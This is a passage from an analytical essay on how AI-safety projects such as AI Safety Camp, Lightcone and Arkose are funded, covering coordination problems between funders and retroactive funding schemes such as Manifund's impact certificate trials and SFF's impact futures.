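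Ngo's grant looks like a rescue if the Long-Term Future Fund did want to support Apart but could not afford to, and more like a case of a weak project failing to stop if Open Philanthropy had studied the programme and decided it was not worth expanding. Apart's output since June does not show which reading is right, because many of its participants might have entered AI safety without it.

### AI Safety Camp

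AI Safety Camp brings people together online to try out research in small teams. When FTX collapsed, the camp froze $255,000 in case the bankrupt company's creditors reclaimed it. Its operations coordinator left, and the two remaining organisers, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, ran the ninth edition as volunteers. Around the start of 2024, the camp appealed for funding for a tenth edition, either a normal version for $313,000 or a minimal one for $58,000.

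In explaining their difficulty, the organisers reported that the same person had evaluated the camp for both SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund. He told them he had been too busy to look closely, but guessed that he was not very interested in most of its projects or in its work on preventing uncontrollable AI.

They had barely applied to Open Philanthropy, except in 2023, when they asked it to replace the frozen FTX money and it declined. Ellen thought the camp did not fit Open Philanthropy's programmes and that his harsh public criticism of its support for AI companies had not helped. He was also unwilling to choose research topics to please its staff. Open Philanthropy's side is also missing from this account.

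Small donors kept AI Safety Camp alive. One gave €5,000. Five others offered $7,000, which the camp warned it would return unless it found another $21,000. It eventually raised just enough for a minimal tenth edition. The organisers appealed again that December for an eleventh (Remmelt, Linsefors and Kralisch, 2024, *Funding Case*). Ellen's fundraising page, *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, shows $45,115 raised of a $300,000 goal, slightly more than the $40,000 needed for 25 projects. That edition ran from January to April 2026 with 27 projects, according to the Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)*.

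SFF has since offered more help, promising to match donations for AI Safety Camp's twelfth edition until the end of March 2026. Up to $90,000 was available when the camp announced the offer. The camp may have become more convincing, or a new panel may have liked it better. In the model, a project gets another chance at funding each time the panel changes.

The camp's record makes it plausible that funders rescued a worthwhile project. By early 2025, AI Safety Camp claimed that its alumni had taken at least 43 jobs in AI safety and started at least ten organisations. Six alumni worked at Apollo Research, including both of its founders, and one employee there said the camp had got him into the field. However, these successes came from earlier editions, some of which paid stipends and gave teams more support, so they do not show that the cheaper editions are as good.

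Running a smaller version also limits the money lost if the camp is weak. The minimal budget is 19% of the normal one, so 2.8 further years of a weak camp would cost about as much as half a year at full size. This excludes the time of participants and underpaid organisers, who might have used it better elsewhere.

### Lightcone Infrastructure

Lightcone Infrastructure runs the forum LessWrong and Lighthaven, an events campus in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy supported it in 2022 and later recommended another $2.96 million over two years. Only $370,000 of this was an "exit grant", for Lightcone's work outside LessWrong and new projects, and Open Philanthropy was still willing to fund the rest.

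Lightcone's main donor then announced, in *An update from Good Ventures*, that it was leaving a few areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. Eli Rose, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy who had worked on Lightcone's grants, later said this happened before his team had decided whether to renew Lightcone's funding. He thought LessWrong had done a lot of good and that many readers could reasonably consider Lightcone one of their best options for a donation.

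Lightcone Infrastructure spent about $3.1 million of donations in 2025 and needed roughly $2 million for 2026. Habryka expected to close Lightcone and sell Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million. SFF could replace only part of the lost money. About half of its recommenders usually have to stay out of decisions on Lightcone because they are friends with its staff. Tallinn is also withholding half of what SFF recommends for Lightcone, up to a total of $1.29 million, after helping it pay for a settlement with the FTX estate.

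Three Manifund regrantors gave $125,000 that winter, about 6% of what Lightcone needed. Lightcone found enough money to keep going and launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026.

The smaller donors' support looks most like a rescue in this case, because Rose, a grantmaker from the departing funder, praised the work and the funder left before judging whether to renew. But Rose's praise was mostly for LessWrong, and he had no strong opinion on Lightcone's other projects. He also suspected that additional money achieved much less at Lightcone than the average dollar did, and warned that the surveys supporting Lightcone mostly reached people who had benefited from it. Donors could therefore agree that Lightcone should survive but disagree about whether it needed $2 million.

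### Projects that closed or changed direction

Arkose, a small nonprofit, shut down despite having many possible funders. It contacted experienced machine learning researchers and offered them individual calls about AI safety. It spoke to 311 people between December 2023 and June 2025. About half gave feedback straight afterwards, and 78% of those said the call had accelerated their involvement.

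Arkose applied to every major funder interested in this kind of work and several minor ones, but received little feedback, and often none. In a last appeal, it sought $200,000 for another year and said it would collect donations only if the offers added up to enough. Arkose closed in 2025. With so little time and guidance, its team preferred closing to reshaping the work to suit funders.

Arkose clearly closed because funders turned it down, but it may have been a good project. Arkose could only guess that funders feared clumsy outreach would put senior researchers off. It closed quickly partly because it refused to continue on a fraction of its budget, whereas AI Safety Camp accepted far less than it wanted and carried on.

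It can be hard to tell whether several funders reached the same conclusion independently or copied one another. In the thread about Apart, a commenter suspected that the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, had run out of money because one major funder withdrew and the others followed. Another replied that several funders who were willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy had considered the group and declined for their own reasons. Neither commenter gave evidence that an outsider could check.

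Other projects stopped without a funder turning them down. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers chose to close it, one ACX grantee returned his money, and the team building drug-trial software switched to AI safety. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) refocused its research while seeking $400,000 to expand, so a shortage of money probably did not force the change.

These examples are too few to show which cause is most common, but they suggest that researchers' own judgment matters. Funders can encourage researchers to use that judgment by letting them keep some of the money while they look for a better project. A researcher whose income depends on renewing the current project has a reason to keep defending it.

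### Funder chicken

A project can also close while several funders want it to survive, because each waits for another to pay. Manifund noticed this "funder chicken" among its regrantors and now sees it across nonprofit funding.

Suppose a project costs $50,000 and every funder values it at $100,000, no matter who pays. A single funder would pay for it. But if several funders decide at the same time without talking, each may hold back in the hope that another will pay, a problem known as the volunteer's dilemma. If each funder is just likely enough to pay that the others find paying and waiting equally attractive, nobody pays 25% of the time with two funders and 44% of the time with six. Adding funders therefore makes this popular project less likely to get money, the opposite of what the first model predicts.

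Real funders can talk to each other and try again, so they should do better than this. But waiting still uses up a project's reserves, and it mostly hurts projects that everyone expects someone else to support. A commenter on Manifund's post recalled reading that SFF recommenders are less likely to fund a project if they think Coefficient will. This is sensible if Coefficient does pay, but the project could go unfunded if Coefficient's staff are hoping that SFF will pay.

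Minimum fundraising targets like those Arkose and AI Safety Camp used protect donors from giving to an organisation that closes anyway, but each donor can still wait and hope that others will reach the target. Lightcone Commons' rule for sharing costs addresses this waiting more directly, at least among funders who admit that they want the project.

### What a refusal tells the next funder

Small funders also face adverse selection, because the projects still looking for money are disproportionately ones that others have rejected. Suppose half of all projects in the first model are good. The table shows the probability that a project is good after a given number of independent refusals, first if funders can pay for everything they like and then if they can afford only half of what they like.

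| Refusals | Enough money | Money for half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 44% |
| 3 | 11% | 32% |
| 6 | 2% | 18% |

Money has often been short. In 2023, Lightspeed Grants received about 600 requests, and Habryka thought that requests totalling $15–20 million met the standard he had used at other funds. The programme eventually gave $9.6 million. Even if all of it had gone to those requests, between a third and a half of the amount they sought would have gone unfunded.

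A funder therefore needs to know why a project has no money. A reviewer asked Apart Research this, and it replied that for much of 2023 it had been a team of two with no time to raise funds. Neel Nanda asked the same question about the blogging fellowship on Manifund and saw no adverse selection.

Leech had a harder case when he gave $10,000 to a philosopher whose project on virtue ethics and AI had "struck out from the usual funders". He considered several explanations for the refusals, including that theory was out of fashion, that the applicant was bad at selling himself and that the other funders did not know his work. Leech had written two technical papers with the philosopher and had seen that he was good at experiments. He admitted that the proposal alone would have worried him. Such firsthand knowledge is a good reason to overrule earlier refusals, because the other funders may not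 have had it.

### Sharing applications and reasons

A common application makes it easy to apply to many funders at once. So does importing applications, as Lightcone Commons did from the Long-Term Future Fund. This helps overlooked projects, but it also puts weak projects before more funders, moving them from the one-funder row of the first table towards the six-funder row.

Funders could counter this by sharing information, but in the model the effect on good projects depends on what they share. If the six funders exchange evidence about results, and this halves each one's chance of backing a weak project from 20% to 10%, the weak project lasts 0.9 further years instead of 2.8, and good projects last as long as before. If they instead share only their decisions, and half the time all six follow one funder's opinion, the weak project again lasts 0.9 years, but a good one lasts only about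 four years instead of 243.

A shared database should therefore record each project's original aims, its results, and the reason for each refusal. The next funder should respond very differently to "We ran out of money", "our donor has left this area" and "we checked the results and were not persuaded". Apart says the Long-Term Future Fund gave it the first answer, and Open Philanthropy gave Lightcone something like the second. Arkose often received no answer that another funder could use.

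## Can retroactive funding reward early bets on unpopular research?

The first funder to back a project takes the biggest risk and usually gains nothing extra by being right. Retroactive funding, which pays for work after its results are known, could change that. An early backer pays for a project and receives a claim on it, called an impact certificate. If the work proves valuable, a later funder buys the certificate, and the early backer recovers the money, perhaps with a profit. In principle, someone who disagrees with the large funders could support an unpopular idea now and sell them the certificate after it succeeds.

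### What an early bet is worth

Suppose a project costs $10,000 and has a 5% chance of producing a result for which a later funder would pay $400,000. The expected payment is 5% of $400,000, or $20,000, so an investor who covers the whole cost would double the money on average. But the investor has a 95% chance of losing the full $10,000. Even someone who backs 20 independent projects like this has a 36% chance of never receiving a payment.

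The investor also risks that the payer will no longer exist when the project ends. If the chance that a funder will be there and keep its promise is only 50%, the expected payment falls to $10,000 and the bet breaks even. At 40%, the investor expects to lose $2,000. If the payment would come after three years and the investor wants a return of 10% a year, the minimum chance of being paid rises from 50% to about 67%.

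The later funder must also be willing to pay far more than the project cost. If the funder only refunded the $10,000, the investor's expected payment would be $500, and nobody would back a long shot. But after running a trial in 2023, Scott Alexander wrote that he would feel ripped off if investors as a group got back much more than they had put in. In the example, the group would get back twice what it put in.

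### Where the idea came from

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed that anyone who does something good could issue a certificate for it and sell it. Buyers would pay as much for a certificate as they would have paid to make the same thing happen. Valuing a certificate is as subjective as ordinary grantmaking, but the buyer can see how the project turned out. Christiano and Grace (2015), in *Why certificates?*, compare buying a certificate to buying a car rather than a share in the carmaker. They describe their own scheme, the Impact Purchase, as a market with few buyers and sellers.

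Later designs start with the retroactive funders, who pay last. In *Toward Impact Markets*, these funders announce what kinds of certificate they want, and they usually become interested only once a project has little risk of failing. Investors bear the risk until then.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also promoted retroactive funding. Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, has run the largest test outside AI safety. It pays for software and other public goods that have already proved useful. Because Optimism mostly pays the builders directly, its rounds are a better test of whether judges can reward past work than of whether investors will back unpopular work in advance.

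### Four small trials

Alexander and the prediction market company Manifold Markets ran the first Manifund trial in 2023. They promised at least $20,000 for forecasting projects that succeeded, and investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. About six months later, five judges valued each project, and the median of their valuations set the price.

According to Alexander's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results*, only one project made a profit at those prices: Max Morawski's classes on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. An investor had bought the whole certificate for $300. Morawski expected about 10 students and got 60, and the certificate sold for $7,500, 25 times what the investor had paid. Alexander and Austin Chen then raised their offers for two other projects they liked, which made those profitable too. Chen was a judge and a final buyer, and he had also invested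 in one of the two. The payments totaled about $31,000, and some of that went to founders who had kept part of their own certificates, so investors as a group lost money.

The investors also misjudged what the judges wanted. Their largest investment, $8,000, subsidised betting on the prediction market Polymarket, and the judges struggled to see what it added. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a website that presents forecasts like a newspaper, because its founder valued it at $20,000. He built it with his own money, and the judges later valued it at $6,000, which would have made it the second most successful project in the trial. He would probably have done better with an ordinary grant.

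Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10. Manifund was happier at first and rated its 2023 work on impact certificates 7 out of 10. It finished three more rounds in early 2024.

| Round | Money up front | Retroactive money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting mini-grants, 2023 | $33,220 | About $31,000 | 3 of 18 projects made a profit |
| Manifold Community Fund, 2023–24 | Little interest from investors | $16,000 | 12 projects received payments |
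| ChinaTalk essay contest, 2024 | None | $6,000 in prizes | No investors took part |
| ACX Grants market, 2024 | About $50,000 | No published payments | 12 projects raised their minimum |

Manifund tried to increase trading in the Manifold Community Fund, which paid for projects useful to Manifold's users. Judges offered to buy certificates every month, but nobody accepted until the final round, because each offer covered only the work done so far. Manifund also added software that always quoted a price, but traders could not bet against a project they had never backed, and prices stayed too high. The best projects had received no money from investors, so Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well.

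The ACX Grants market was for applicants whom Alexander had turned down. Five funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the Long-Term Future Fund, agreed to consider their projects a year later. Together these funders gave away roughly $5–33 million a year, according to *Retro funder profile and Manifund team recs ACX Grants 2024*, so investors had wealthy potential buyers. Investors still showed less interest than Manifund had hoped. Manifund therefore gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest, and a donor added $5,000 for one who had written especially thoughtful comments. The volunteers allocated about $17,000 of this charity money, roughly a third of the market's total investment.

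The funders had promised to treat each finished project like a new proposal that was certain to succeed. In *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds*, written a year later, Alexander admitted that this was too vague, since a finished project, unlike a new proposal, has a track record. He was still deciding between asking experts what the results were worth and somehow disguising old projects as new ones. None of the five funders appears to have published any payments from this market.

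In 2024 Manifund wrote that it had found no case in which certificates improved funding decisions. Its 2026 account, *What happened to impact markets*, explains that the mechanism was too complicated to be worthwhile for small sums. Manifund still considers impact markets the best way known to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale, but small trials have given other funders little reason to join. Nobody signed up for a session Manifund proposed on the subject at a conference where Christiano, Alexander and Oliver Habryka were speaking.

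### How SFF's impact futures work

SFF uses a similar idea without investors or private profit. Jaan Tallinn or an SFF adviser selects "speculators," who recommend fast grants from Tallinn's money. Their combined budget has grown fivefold since 2022, to about $20 million. Each speculator can approve a grant alone, sometimes within a week of the application, but is expected to tell the others.

The early grant counts towards whatever the next S-process round recommends. If an organisation has already received $50,000 and the round recommends $120,000, it gets another $70,000. If the round recommends only $30,000, the organisation keeps its $50,000 and gets nothing more.

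SFF then adjusts the speculator's budget through what it calls an impact future. In SFF's example, a speculator called Alice has a budget of $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for the imaginary Beta Institute, which leaves her with $150,000. In the next round, the recommenders' curves show how valuable that $50,000 was compared with the best dollar in the round. If it was about two-thirds as valuable, the grant is worth $33,000 in "first dollars".

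Tallinn decides how much to add to speculators' budgets in total, and SFF divides this sum in proportion to the value of their grants. If a speculator makes a grant of size g and the round values it at v first dollars, the new budget is:

new budget = old budget − g + m × v

Here m is Tallinn's total divided by the combined value of all the speculation grants in the round. If m is 3, Alice's budget grows by 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, to $249,000. She never receives this money herself. If she is also a recommender, SFF removes her valuations before making the calculation.

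The formula gives Alice little reason to take long shots. SFF caps the value of each dollar at 1, so v can never exceed g, and she can get back at most m times what she spent. When m is 3, she breaks even on any grant that the recommenders consider at least a third as good as the round's best dollar. But if she backs a project with a 5% chance of winning them over completely and a 95% chance of seeming worthless, she can expect to get back only 15 cents per dollar. The investor in the earlier example faced the same odds but could earn 40 times the cost of the project.

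The timing also favours conventional grants. Impact futures settle in the next round, which may be only months away, and SFF generally does not track what grantees do with their money, so the recommenders may know little more about the project than Alice did. Her budget depends mostly on whether they share her opinion of the proposal.

SFF lets speculators fund projects that the round's judges are unlikely to value, as long as they accept the effect on their budgets. Some early grants suggest that speculators did this. SFF lists $20,000 for a cave exploration society and at least seven grants for teaching mathematics, science or coding, alongside AI safety work. The list does not show how judges in later rounds valued those grants.

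### Speculators as gatekeepers

Speculators also largely control which applications reach an S-process round, since recommenders rarely admit one without a speculation grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees consideration to applicants who receive such a grant no later than two weeks after the deadline.

An unusual project needs a grant from only one of about 40 speculators for the panel to consider it. The smallest grants on SFF's early list are $10,000, or 2.5% of a typical speculator's $400,000 budget, so a speculator can afford to be wrong about several such projects.

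However, speculators who want to protect their budgets have a reason to keep out projects that the panel will dislike. At least four of the 18 speculators SFF names have also served as recommenders: Zvi Mowshowitz, Nate Soares, Irene Solaiman and Nell Watson. An applicant whom every speculator ignores depends on a recommender noticing the application anyway.

### Repayment in Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons has no such gate, but it also repays people who make early grants. If a direct grantor uses a funder's budget to give a project $10,000 between rounds, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to the project goes back into the grantor's budget. Habryka hopes that eventually most successful applicants will get at least part of their money from direct grantors within one or two weeks of applying.

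By default, repayment restores a grantor's budget without increasing it. Funders can add money for grantors whose choices did especially well, or refund part of a grant that nearly qualified. SFF's formula can increase budgets automatically, whereas Lightcone Commons lets each funder decide whether to increase them.

Repayment alone can get money to projects sooner, but it does not increase the variety of work funded. Suppose a grantor starts with $100,000 and the rounds later repay 80% of what the grantor gives. By reusing the repayments, the grantor can eventually make grants worth $500,000. A grantor with more unusual tastes, who gets back only 20%, can make grants worth $125,000. Both spend exactly $100,000 on work that the rounds do not fund. The more conventional grantor's other $400,000 reaches projects sooner, but the rounds would have funded those projects anyway, unless the early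 money produced results that changed the rounds' decisions.

A commenter on Manifund's post about Timaeus suggested a broader version, in which any large funder that supports a project would repay the small funder who funded it first. Small funders would then have a reason to back projects they expect Coefficient Giving to support later, instead of leaving them to Coefficient. This would reduce funder chicken, but it would also encourage small funders to think like Coefficient.

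### When does dissent pay?

In all these schemes, early backers do best by predicting what the later judge will like. They can be rewarded for being early even if they agree with that judge about everything, but they are rewarded for disagreeing only if the judge later comes to share their view.

Suppose two projects each cost $10,000, and an investor thinks each has a 50% chance of producing valuable work. The later funder will pay $40,000 for work it considers valuable. The funder already likes the first project's approach and will recognise a good result, so the expected payment is $20,000. The funder is sceptical of the second, and good work has only a 30% chance of persuading it, so the expected payment is $6,000 and the investor should expect to lose $4,000. Competition may raise the price of the popular project's certificate, but the unpopular project still needs $10,000 to go ahead.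 To break even on the unpopular project, the investor needs good work to have at least a 50% chance of persuading the funder.

Supporters can reply that this is what retroactive funding is for. Evidence that arrives between the bet and the payment can persuade a sceptic. In one small example, investors had valued Morawski's classes at only $300, but even people who didn't share his enthusiasm could see afterwards that 60 students had turned up.

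The judges in the 2023 trial valued another project before there was enough evidence of whether it worked. Devansh Mehta was using blockchain technology to build a much more ambitious impact market in India. One judge, Marcus Abramovitch, thought the work so far was worth $50,000, more than twice what the other judges assigned to all 18 projects combined. Mehta was offered the median valuation, $1,000. Alexander felt that the judges had failed Mehta, because the project was unfinished and they had gone back to predicting whether a strange idea would work.

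He let Mehta and his main investor choose between taking the $1,000 and keeping their certificates until the project was complete, when he would buy them for whatever he then thought the project was worth, up to $10,000. Waiting would pay more on average if they saw more than a 10% chance of getting the full amount. A longer deadline gives an unpopular project more time to prove itself, but it also increases the risk that the payer will be gone by then.

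The choice of judges matters too. Taking the median gave Abramovitch no more power than a lone enthusiast on a committee. If each judge had controlled a separate budget, he could have rewarded the project himself, and investors would have needed to persuade only one judge. The five funders in the 2024 market gave investors some choice of judge, but most specialised in particular causes. Alexander warned investors that a project might have only one or two possible buyers.

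These bets are difficult in AI safety because results often don't settle disagreements. A software tool that other researchers adopt could win over a sceptical funder within a year, but a theory about systems that nobody has built yet may remain as controversial as it was at the start. The 53-fold return that Manifund calculated for Timaeus also depends on the approval of a later funder, Coefficient, so paying regrantors by this measure would reward them for anticipating Coefficient's opinion.

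### Paying for dangerous luck

A retroactive funder who looks only at results may reward projects that should never have started. Suppose a project has an even chance of doing $400,000 worth of good or $1 million worth of harm. On average, it does $300,000 worth of harm. But an investor who puts in $10,000 would receive $200,000 on average if a funder pays the full value of a success and nobody charges the investor for the harm. A single careless funder is enough to create this incentive, so this is another case of the unilateralist's curse.

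Alexander tried to prevent this in the 2024 market. In his announcement, reproduced on a Manifund wiki page, he said the organisers would screen out projects that risked severe harm. He would also encourage the final funders not to pay for work that, judging by what people knew beforehand, could have caused harm. He considered AI safety and community-building especially risky in this respect, and earlier rounds had avoided them.

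Under this rule, the funder in the example should pay nothing even if the project succeeds. The rule removes the incentive, but the funder has to judge how dangerous the project looked at the start, which is the kind of prediction retroactive funding was supposed to avoid. The rule also works against research that is unpopular because people think it is dangerous. If they are wrong, the screeners may make the same mistake.

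Speculators at SFF and direct grantors on Lightcone Commons have less reason to gamble, because a successful grant adds to their grant budgets, not their personal money. Funders on Lightcone Commons can also review each direct grant themselves, ask the platform's staff to go through a simple checklist, or let the money go out as soon as possible.

### Legal limits on profit

American securities law makes it hard to sell shares in charitable projects to the public. In 2023, investors had to be worth more than $1 million or earn at least $200,000 a year. Anyone could invest in the 2024 market, but they could only donate their winnings to other charities. Some of Manifund's volunteers disliked even this mild emphasis on returns.

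Recording certificates on a blockchain does not solve the problem. *Impact certificates on a blockchain* finds no technical barriers but describes the legal position in the United States and Britain as complicated and risky.

Manifund now suggests that more founders set up ordinary companies instead of charities. A small funder could buy shares early, and a large one could later pay the company a prize or invest at a higher price. In *Apply For An ACX Grant (2025)* (2025), Alexander similarly planned to replace some grants with agreements giving ACX Grants a claim on future shares. Some of his earlier grantees had become valuable companies, and he wanted to spend part of the gains from any future successes on new grants.

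Shares reward commercial success, though, which can be very different from doing good. Shares suit a company that sells a safety tool to AI developers, because its early backers can profit even if no philanthropist approves of it. A team working on an unpopular theory usually has nothing to sell, so its backers would still have to wait for a large funder to change its mind and offer a prize.
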